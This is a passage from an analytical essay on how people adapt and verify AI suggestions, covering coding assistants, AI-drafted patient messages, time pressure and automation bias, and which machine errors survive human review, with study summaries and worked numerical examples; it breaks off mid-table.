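Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. When they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues list unreliable suggestions among the likely reasons why tasks took longer with AI. The developers also said that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the project, the kind a long-time maintainer has. This is another example of private information, and it may explain why they rewrote code that would have been acceptable elsewhere.

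These figures are now dated. They describe the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they came from large, old projects with strict standards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which developers used 27% to 46% of the assistant's recommendations.

By 2026, companies were reporting how much of their finished code came from AI, which is a different measure from how much AI output people keep. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, Google's chief executive said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. At the payments company Stripe, AI agents produce more than 1,300 accepted batches of changes each week with no human-written code.

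These numbers measure who wrote the code, but not how much a person changed the AI's proposal. Suppose an engineer dislikes how an AI agent stored customers' addresses and tells it to use a different method. The agent rewrites the code, and she approves it. Every line comes from the machine, yet she has substantially adapted its first suggestion. Another engineer might approve the first version without reading it, and her code would also count as fully AI-generated. Researchers would need the engineers' instructions and the rejected versions, as well as the final code, to tell these cases apart.

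*Vibe Coding* also describes activity records from 22,000 developers, in which time spent reviewing code grew several times faster than individual output. People may be checking the machine's code more carefully, or they may just have more of it to review, but in either case we can't tell what they change.

### Influence that remains after rewriting

A suggestion can affect what people write even if they copy none of it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical question, and bullet points with ideas and a structure for the creative task.

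People who write about the same story will use some of the same words whether or not they see a suggestion, so the researchers also compared the unaided texts with the suggestion that other participants had seen. If seeing the suggestion had no effect, aided and unaided texts should resemble it equally.

| Similarity to the suggestion | Without seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
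| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The scores use different scales, so we can compare them across a row but not down a column. The differences were mostly small. The score for shared words is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If each text had 100 distinct words, the rise from 0.093 to 0.108 would mean sharing about 19 or 20 words instead of 17. The difference in the meaning score could be chance, and the evidence for shared words is borderline. The researchers tested several measures on a small group and describe their tests as exploratory, so the results are preliminary.

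Participants' accounts suggest more AI influence than their texts do. After the task with AI, 37 of the 47 said they had used the suggestion. Of those, 22 said it had given them direction, while only 10 mentioned its wording. Of all 47, 28 indicated that they would have written something different without it.

The two kinds of evidence also point to different tasks. The texts became more similar to the suggestion mainly in the analytical task, where people saw a complete answer. But more people reported using the bullet points (22) than the complete answer (15), although about half of the participants saw each. Bullet points may supply ideas without sentences to copy, and so have little effect on a writer's wording. Or some people who read the complete answer may have picked up its phrasing without noticing. Welzel and Vincent can't separate these explanations, because the task and the form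 of the suggestion changed together.

A measure of shared wording would have missed much of what participants said they took from the AI. Self-reports can also be unreliable, because people may not know where an idea came from. In a small follow-up, four students wrote in an editor that showed how closely their text resembled the AI output they had consulted. One had expected a higher score for structure. Another decided after seeing the scores that she could rely on the AI more.

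The experiment didn't measure whether the suggestions changed anyone's opinion. A writer could replace every word of a suggested argument and still be persuaded by it. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people suggestions arguing for opposite conclusions, then ask for their views, much as Choi and colleagues compared pension portfolios after two different suggestions.

After the customer-support agents got the assistant, their messages became less similar to their own earlier ones, especially among less skilled agents. The messages of the most and least skilled agents also became more similar to each other, rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Some of these changes must come from agents copying suggestions, and some may come from customers asking about different things.

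Software failures are a better test of lasting influence, because they left some agents without suggestions for minutes or hours. Agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month still handled chats faster during these failures than they had before the assistant arrived. Agents who had often departed from the suggestions did not improve in this way. The estimates are imprecise, and the chats during failures may have been unusual. But if the first group had learned from the suggestions, the machine was still influencing replies that the agents wrote themselves, and there was no draft to compare those replies with.

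## The mental effort of adapting, and what time pressure does to it

Adapting a suggestion usually takes more steps than accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a patient on blood pressure tablets writes that she feels dizzy and asks whether she can stop taking them. A machine drafts a reply with the advice to keep taking the tablets, drink more water and book a check-up in two weeks.

To adapt this draft well, the doctor has to switch her attention to it from whatever she was doing, read it, and later pick up where she left off. Longer drafts take longer to read, and she has to read even the drafts she throws away.

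Next she compares the draft with her own view. If she doesn't have one yet, she has to form it after reading the draft's answer, which makes it harder to think of a different one.

To verify the draft, the doctor checks it against the patient's record, looking up the dose and the latest blood pressure readings while keeping in mind what the draft recommends. She also has to notice what the draft leaves out, in this case a question about whether the patient has fainted, even though nothing in the text points to the omission.

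Then she makes her changes, such as asking the patient to come in tomorrow. Finally, she checks the result, because changing one part can make another part wrong. If the draft also told the patient to record her blood pressure for the two weeks before the check-up, that advice no longer makes sense.

Rejecting the draft would spare her most of these steps, but she would have to write the whole reply herself. When she adapts it, she can save time by skipping steps. Comparing and verifying are the easiest to skip, because the final text doesn't show whether she did them.

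### How researchers measure the effort

The best-known questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed they felt, how hard they worked, how frustrated they were and how well they think they did. The ratings cover the whole task, so they can't show whether the effort went into verifying or typing.

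Eye tracking shows where someone looks from moment to moment. Its basic unit is the fixation, a short period in which the gaze stays in about the same place. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, set the minimum length of a fixation at a tenth of a second. Long fixations can mean that a person is thinking hard or that she is unsure. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, so wider pupils may only mean that she has looked at a darker part of the screen.

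Response time is the easiest measure to collect, since most software records it. But a fast response can mean either that the suggestion was easy to check or that the operator didn't check it.

These measures can give different results. In a five-week pilot of such drafts, described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), clinicians' scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved, but the time they spent reading and writing didn't change. Garcia and colleagues suggest this may be because editing is less tiring than writing. The clinicians' high expectations of the tool may also have affected their ratings. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their scoping review. Time savings were inconsistent across pilots, even though many clinicians felt less burdened.

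### When drafts save time

Whether drafts save time overall depends on how often people use them, because people spend time reading the unused ones too. If an operator reads every draft, her average time per message is:

reading + share used × (verifying + editing) + (1 − share used) × composing

Without drafts, it is just the composing time. Drafts therefore save time only if:

reading < share used × (composing − verifying − editing)

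Suppose composing a reply takes the doctor 120 seconds, reading a draft takes 15, verifying it takes 40 and editing it takes 20. Each draft she uses replaces 120 seconds of composing with 60 seconds of verifying and editing, which saves 60 seconds, not counting the reading. Since she spends 15 seconds reading every draft, the drafts save her time overall only if she uses more than 15/60, or 25%, of them.

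By the same rule, drafts may not help with short replies. If composing took only 70 seconds, each used draft would save 10 seconds but take 15 to read, so drafts would waste time even if she used them all. But a shorter message might come with a shorter draft, which would take less time to read and verify.

If she stops verifying the drafts she uses, each one saves 100 seconds, and drafts save time overall once she uses more than 15% of them, instead of 25%. At 20% use, drafts would add 3 seconds to the average message if she verified the ones she used, and save 5 seconds if she didn't. A clinic that measured only time would record skipping verification as an improvement.

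### The New York records

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed activity logs from 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. Between October 2023 and August 2024, staff started from an AI-drafted reply in 19.4% of the cases where the software showed them one. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

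That 19.4% is below the illustrative threshold of 25%, but the real threshold depends on how long staff took over each step. We can estimate roughly from the recorded times if we treat the medians as averages. In 100 replies, the 19.4 used drafts would save about 466 seconds. Staff would lose that saving if they spent an average of six seconds on each of the 80.6 drafts they set aside.

The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. If the 19.4% refers only to messages that got a reply, staff used about 4% of all drafts, and the time saved averages about one second per draft written. The time lost to unused drafts depends on how many of them staff opened.

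The 24 seconds may not be a real saving either. Staff chose when to use a draft, and may have used drafts mostly for messages that were quick to answer anyway. The 355 seconds may also include time staff spent reading a draft before deciding to start afresh. Using a draft also took slightly more steps in the software.

Improvements to the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Staff, especially physicians, preferred drafts that were short and full of information. Shorter drafts help because people use more of them and spend less time reading the ones they don't use. In the illustration, cutting reading time from 15 seconds to 10 would lower the threshold from 25% to about 17%.

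The Dutch hospital had a similar trade-off, where Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that longer reading times cancelled out the faster drafting.

### How much editing a draft needs

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing work by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A language model searched the draft for content matching each sentence in the clinician's reply. The clinician would have to add any sentence that had no match in the draft, and delete anything in the draft that had no match in the reply.

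Suppose a doctor wants to send five sentences, and the draft has ten, two of which match hers. The draft covers 40% of her reply, but only 20% of the draft is useful to her. She has to delete eight sentences and write three. The researchers combine the two percentages into a single score, their harmonic mean, which here is 27%.

This is close to the best result in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, covered 43% of the clinicians' replies when the researchers told it what kinds of content to consider. Only 20% of what it wrote matched their replies, and its score on the two measures combined was 26%. Seegmiller and colleagues describe that score as a 26% reduction in edits, counting additions and deletions equally.

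That reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and writing the whole reply. In the example, the doctor makes 11 changes instead of 15. Without a draft, she would have written five sentences and deleted nothing. The draft saves her from writing two sentences but gives her eight to delete, so it saves time only if she can read and delete a sentence in less than a quarter of the time it takes to write one. Verifying the two sentences she keeps would take extra time.

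The score may also overstate the work because clinicians answer the same message differently, and a doctor might keep a sentence she wouldn't have written herself. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 24%, though many of those replies would presumably have been acceptable to send.

Some of the differences went beyond preference. Three small models without special instructions or training included questions about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians included them in 36% of their replies. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of the models' drafts and 34% of the clinicians' replies. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the research, describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment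 in her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

That edit is only a sentence long, so a count of edits makes it look easy. The hard part is noticing that the suggestion gives a plausible answer where a question was needed.

According to Dartmouth, physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing replies themselves, but the team hasn't yet measured editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. He says physicians he works with report that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

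### What happens when there isn't enough time

Now suppose the doctor has only 50 seconds per message. Writing a full reply takes 120 seconds, and reading, verifying and editing a draft takes 75, so neither fits. She could read the draft and send it unchanged, write a very short reply of her own, or rush every step. She could also skip verification, since reading and editing take only 35 seconds.

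Someone editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient might soften the tone, remove a sentence and add the patient's name without checking the advice. The reply would look adapted, but any errors in the advice could remain. One hypothesis is that time pressure makes this more common, so people would keep making visible changes but catch fewer errors.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automated checker on 1,570 drafts. It found 0.69 errors per draft among those that staff had discarded and 0.27 among the 132 that they had used. Staff seem to have avoided many of the worst drafts, but the ones they used still contained errors to catch.

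To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would assign time limits at random and record which suggestions were faulty, which ones people checked and what they changed. None of the experiments below did all of this, but some tested parts of the hypothesis.

### Faster answers to logic puzzles

Participants in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) played doctors who prescribed medicines to aliens. Each alien had symptoms and its own treatment rules, which participants could work through to find the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. "Overreliance" was the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that people followed.

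The second of two experiments had 316 participants, half of whom worked with a timer that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. Some participants got no help, some saw the AI's recommendation from the start, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and a fourth group got a mixture. Inferior medicines earned half a point, and the AI alone would have scored 70%.

| Help | Seconds per alien, untimed → timed | Score, untimed → timed | Overreliance, untimed → timed |
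|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| AI's answer first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's answer first, the timer nearly halved the time they took and raised overreliance by 18 percentage points. Their score fell by only three points, because the AI was usually right, while the score of people without AI fell by 15. Time pressure therefore made the AI more valuable on average, but it also made people more likely to accept its mistakes.

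The result fits the idea that people check less when rushed. Some may still have checked that the suggested medicine treated the symptoms, without comparing it with the others. An inferior medicine would pass that quick check, because only a comparison shows that there is a better one.

The first experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase in overreliance under time pressure. When recommendations were shown at the start, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it. But the same people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and those who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so their untimed blocks were a poor measure of unhurried work.

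Participants in both experiments had to choose a single medicine, so they couldn't adapt a recommendation. The results are evidence about whether people check recommendations, but not about whether they make cosmetic changes instead of checking.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

When a task calls for a numerical answer, people can move part of the way towards an AI's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the same people assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

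The researchers measured how far people's answers shifted relative to the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. The measure counts any change from the first answer, even one away from the AI's estimate, so someone who first said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and then said 35% would score 0.17. If people guess less consistently when they are rushed, their scores will therefore rise even if they don't rely on the AI more.

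Wrong AI estimates overturned correct human estimates in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% in each case. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells needed for a particular genetic test.

In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Rosbach and colleagues report the difference only descriptively.

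Across all the images, the AI helped. People's average error was 12.2 points with the AI and the countdown, and 13.6 points with neither. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would see no reason to give staff more time.

### Time to think, and when help arrives

People don't necessarily check more when they have more time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to play city council members. A company had polluted the town's water and offered to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents that varied in relevance and reliability, then wrote an essay justifying their decision to accept or reject the offer.

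Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could consult a chatbot the whole time, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all. The chatbot had access to the documents. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, but also for citing the documents and judging whether they were trustworthy.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
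|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal is unlikely to be chance, but the differences between individual groups are less certain. With 10 minutes, the groups that had the chatbot early did not score significantly higher than the group that never had it, and with 30 minutes no two groups differed significantly.

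People who started on their own gained three to four points from the extra 20 minutes, while those who started with the chatbot gained about one. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered about two of the seven documents well enough to summarise them, while those who never had it remembered three. Those with the chatbot were also worse at judging which documents to trust.

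These people had time to read the documents but didn't seem to use it for that. This complicates the hypothesis by suggesting that people may skip checking simply because they already have an answer. Time pressure would then be only one of the causes.

Only 4% to 15% of participants with the chatbot pasted its text into their essays, but 64% to 94% had sentences that overlapped with its wording. Most essays would therefore have looked like the participants' own work. Some of the overlap must come from the documents that both the chatbot and the participants used. The researchers found no case in testing where the chatbot misreported a document, so participants who trusted it without checking would have missed few errors.

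### Watching the chat or the task

Eye tracking can show whether people look at anything besides the suggestion, which they usually have to do to verify it. In the experiment by Oveisi and Manjunatha, 13 people searched a simulated building for victims, whose health declined with every move. In two of three 15-minute trials, they could press a key to get directions from an AI system and see the victims' health for five seconds.

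With the AI, people collected more points and rescued more victims per move, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total. They looked at the building less and at the chat more, and their fixations were shorter on average. Their pupil size also varied more, which may reflect greater mental effort or just switching between two parts of the screen.

The researchers divided participants into "experts" and "novices" based on earlier tests of attention and visual search. The experts had no experience of rescue work. They kept more of their attention on the building and scanned it more actively when the AI was available. Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret this as a habit of checking the AI's advice against the scene, but people who did better on those tests may also have found it easier to watch two things at once.

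The experiment didn't test wrong advice, and every trial had the same time limit. We therefore don't know whether looking at the building more would have helped the experts catch an error, or whether they would still have looked at it more with less time.

### Shorter alerts for drone supervisors

Making a suggestion quicker to take in is one way to leave time for checking it. In Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), *Must AI Spell It Out?*, 114 people each supervised four simulated drones for a series of 17-second scenes. The screen showed 24 numbers that changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Before each scene, they got a briefing about some of the coming problems.

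A voice assistant alerted two groups of participants to problems. For one group, it named every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. For the other group, it chose what to leave out based on what the briefing had covered. If a participant already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the alert might be just "battery low".

Participants caught 85.8% of problems with the adaptive alerts and 78.5% with the full ones. The benefit came mainly from scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems, because the adaptive assistant focused on the ones people didn't expect. Shorter wording therefore can't explain the whole gain.

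The shortened alerts required some thought. People took about 0.6 seconds longer to find the right number after a shortened alert ended than after a full one. But full alerts lasted 2.8 seconds on average and shortened ones 1.7, so people found the number about half a second sooner overall.

The two groups' ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly, though a small difference could still exist. Since everyone had an assistant, the experiment can't show whether alerts make supervision easier or harder than no alerts. People's beliefs about the drones at the end of a scene were no more accurate with the adaptive alerts. One participant said that "each one was forgotten as the next came up".

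Both assistants gave only true alerts, and participants could confirm each alert by glancing at a number. A doctor who has to search a patient's record can't verify a draft that quickly.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement probably comes from which stage of the decision is rushed. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Giving people less time for their first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

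This makes sense if people who run out of time tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the machine's if they saw its suggestion first, or their own if they had just given one. The alien experiment fits this, since the timer raised overreliance more when people saw the AI's answer first. So does the essay experiment, where people who had 10 minutes and got the chatbot at the end added an average of only 0.68 arguments once it was available. The pathologists had given their own answers at least two weeks earlier, so they probably didn't have them in mind.

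The experiments also measured different behaviours that can count as reliance: following a wrong recommendation, moving closer to an estimate and looking at a chat window. These don't necessarily increase together. For example, the AI's apparent influence on the pathologists increased, but the number of correct judgements they overturned stayed the same.

The effect of time pressure also depends on how long checking takes. People with little time can keep checking if it takes one second, but if it takes 40 seconds out of 50, they have to cut back on checking or on other parts of the task. A soft limit like the alien timer also lets people run over when they think a case deserves it, while a screen that closes automatically does not.

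The alien puzzles support the idea that people check less under time pressure, and the essays show that people can write in their own words while learning less about the evidence behind what they write. But none of these experiments shows people replacing verification with cosmetic edits, and none tested whether hurried people edit as much as unhurried ones while catching fewer errors.

### More options than anyone can review

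In the examples so far, the operator considered one suggestion at a time. The US Air Force's 2025 trials of AI for planning military operations involved far more. According to the US Department of War, in one trial two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines created 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone.

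At the illustrative 40 seconds each, verifying 6,000 solutions would take one person about 67 hours. Even glancing at each for five seconds would take more than eight hours. The Department of War said the software's accuracy was comparable to human performance, but also described a case in which adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Without that adjustment, a planner who picked five of that system's options at random would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one that was invalid.

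The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports better results from a later trial. An officer who led the trials says AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. These are the service's own initial figures, and they compare the best machine with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't typically cover this kind of scenario, which may have put the human planners at a disadvantage.

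The U.S. Air Force presents the large number of plans as an advantage because it keeps options open, even though "only some are executed". But someone still has to choose, and with 300 options per problem, the software would probably have to rank or filter them first. A planner who reviews only the top five can't adapt any of the other 295, and the best plan may be among them if she has information the software lacks, such as that a particular road has flooded.

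## Which machine errors survive adaptation

An operator who adapts a suggestion may remove the machine's error, shrink it or leave it unchanged. The result depends largely on the kind of error. Some errors vary in size, like a forecast that is too high, while others, like a missing warning, are either present or not.

### Errors in numbers

When a person moves part of the way towards a suggested number, the error in her final answer is a weighted average of the machine's error and the error in her first answer:

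final error = w × machine error + (1 − w) × operator error

Suppose, for illustration, that the shop manager's weight of advice, w, is always 0.4. In October the right order is 100 coats, the program suggests 160 and her own first forecast is 90. The program's error is +60 and hers is −10, so she orders 118 coats, which is 18 too many. In November the right order is 160 and the program suggests that, but her first forecast is 110. She orders 130, which is 30 too few.

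| Weight on the suggestion | Error in October | Error in November |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | −10 | −50 |
| 0.4 | +18 | −30 |
| 1 (copy it) | +60 | 0 |
| 0.1 in October, 0.9 in November | −3 | −5 |

If the manager always gives the program's suggestion a weight of 0.4, she removes 60% of the program's mistake from the October order but leaves 60% of her own mistake in the November order. To do well in both months, she would need some way to tell, before the coats are sold, whether the mistake is the program's or hers.

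The October result also depends on luck. The program's forecast was too high and her first forecast was too low, so her error cancelled some of the program's. If her first forecast had been 20 coats too high instead, her final error would have been +36. When both forecasts err in the same direction, no weighted average of them is more accurate than the better one.

A smaller error isn't always less harmful, either. Suppose a patient should get 5 mg of a drug and can safely take at most 10 mg, but the machine suggests 50 mg. A doctor who moved 40% of the way from 5 to 50 would prescribe 23 mg, which removes more than half of the machine's error but is still an overdose.

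### Errors that stay or go

In practice, a doctor who reads "50 mg" in a draft either keeps that dose or replaces it, rather than averaging it with their own. Most errors in text are also either corrected or left in place. If a draft omits the warning to seek help after fainting, softening the tone elsewhere doesn't partly correct the omission. Partial use therefore protects the patient only if the doctor happens to change the faulty part.

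We can follow such errors through a clinic with illustrative numbers. Out of 1,000 drafts, 5% contain a serious error, which makes 50 faulty drafts. Staff use 60% of them, or 30, and correct the error in 40% of those, or 12. The other 18 errors reach patients:

errors delivered = drafts × share faulty × share of faulty drafts used × share left uncorrected

Staff can reduce the number of errors that reach patients by discarding more of the faulty drafts or by correcting more of the errors in the drafts they use. If they used only 30% of the faulty drafts, 15 would remain and 9 errors would reach patients. Correcting 70% of the errors instead of 40% would have the same effect. Chen and colleagues found that discarded drafts contained more errors than used ones, which suggests that staff already screen out some faulty drafts before editing.

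A more accurate machine doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that reach patients, because staff may respond by using more drafts and checking them less. If the share of faulty drafts fell to 2.5%, but staff used 90% of them and corrected only 20% of the errors, 18 faulty replies per 1,000 drafts would still reach patients. The calculation leaves out mistakes that staff make when writing their own replies or editing drafts.

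### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how physicians correct AI drafts by asking 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

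PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one fixed all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each error.

For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the physicians missed the error, but only seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the draft unedited. So between four and eight must have edited the draft and left the error in.

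The range is narrower for the child with ketoacidosis, because Medical Economics reports that five physicians flagged the problem. Eleven to 13 physicians edited that draft, so six to eight of them, more than half, missed the ketoacidosis and sent the child's family an edited message about stomach viruses.

An edit is thus poor evidence that someone has checked a draft, but a missed error doesn't prove that nobody checked. A physician may have read the message carefully and failed to recognise the symptoms, or may not have known that the vaccination guidance had changed. The published totals don't separate these cases from those in which nobody checked the draft.

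Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing mostly sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error. If so, people may catch an even smaller share of errors in a clinic where faulty drafts are rarer.

The simulation is too small to give a reliable rate. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to nearly one in two. With only one example of each kind of error, we also can't tell whether physicians are bad at spotting missed emergencies in general or whether this case was hard. All the physicians worked for one hospital system, and they may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer. The results also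 don't show how the drafts affected their judgement, since some physicians might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug without a draft. Measuring that effect would require a second group to answer the same messages without AI.

### When review removes most errors

Other reviewers have done much better. In *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), who followed 217 notes that doctors at two American health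 organisations had dictated in 2016.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists, whose job is to correct such texts, reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. The doctors then removed about half of those that remained. Transcriptionists had already missed the errors that reached the doctors, so the smaller reduction doesn't mean that doctors are worse reviewers. But some doctors seem not to have read their notes at all. Transcriptionists put a conspicuous row of question marks where they can't make out a word, so that the doctor can fill it in. These marks were still in 16 of the signed notes, and in three of them the missing word was clinically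 significant.

The transcriptionists had two advantages that a doctor with an AI-written draft lacks. They could compare the text with a recording, so they didn't have to rely on memory or medical judgement to know what it should say. Many of the software's mistakes also looked odd on the page, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry", or "cereal" for "serial" in the name of a procedure. A language model's draft usually reads smoothly even when it is wrong, so the results for speech recognition probably overstate how many of its errors review would remove.

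Even in these conditions, finding errors was hard. Two research annotators independently marked the errors in a sample of 33 notes. Each missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

People can also catch most errors without a recording if they can test the suggestion themselves. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 48 people a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, together with a plan from GPT-4. The model solved only about a third of such puzzles, so most of the 48 probably received a wrong plan. Three people accepted a wrong plan and two submitted it. Checking a plan means following a few moves in one's head, and 78% of people in a separate group had solved one of these puzzles unaided. But people who could check the plans this well had little need of them, since accuracy, time and mental load were about the same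 in a group that worked without them.

### Why omissions are harder to see

One error that survived every stage in Zhou's notes was a missing abbreviation. A doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", meaning only as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note reads like a complete instruction, but it means the patient should take the opioid every four hours whether or not they need it.

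Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because a false statement gives the reader something to check. If a draft says that a patient takes 50 mg of a drug, the doctor can compare that with the record. To notice an omission, she must already have in mind what the draft should contain. A ten-sentence draft makes a limited number of claims but could have left out any number of things. In another of Zhou's examples, the software shortened a list of four allergies to one, "yellow dye", and nothing in the shortened list suggested that three others were missing.

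Speech recognition gives weak evidence that omissions survive review more often than other errors. Deleted words made up 34.7% of all errors in the software's text, 37.7% after transcriptionists edited it, and 40.5% in the signed notes. The share rose because reviewers were slightly more likely to fix other errors than to restore deleted words.

Newer tools, which summarise a whole conversation between doctor and patient, also leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite rates of 1.47% for hallucinations (statements with no basis in the conversation) and 3.45% for omissions. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of the sentences in the note and the second is a share of the sentences in the transcript. Researchers classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

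Suppose a conversation runs to 200 sentences and the note to 40. At these rates, the average note would contain about 0.6 hallucinations, 0.3 of them major, and about 6.9 omissions, 1.2 of them major. An omission is less likely to be major than a hallucination, but omissions are so much more common that they would account for most of the major errors. A reviewer who checked every statement in the note would still miss these omissions.

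Biro and colleagues' results don't settle whether omissions are harder to catch than visible errors. The two drafts that overlooked an emergency lacked a warning, while the typo was visible on the page. But 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, so the typo can't have been much easier to catch than the missing warnings.

### Mistakes that the operator shares

Review adds little if the operator would have made the same mistake. Suppose the doctors in the illustrative clinic would have given the same wrong advice in 15 of the 30 faulty drafts they use. Those 15 will look right to them however carefully they read. To correct 40% of all 30 errors, they would have to catch 12 of the other 15, or 80%.

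Operators and machines often share errors because they learned from the same material. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about research, where human and machine judgements may agree because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. Some cases are also hard for both, such as a fracture that barely shows on an X-ray.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) collected data on seven sets of medical decisions, covering knee scans, heart tracings, spinal X-rays and several kinds of endoscopy. Clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded whether each of the three answers was right.

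Adding up the seven sets gives 6,068 cases in which the AI was wrong:

| Clinician's first answer | AI errors | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
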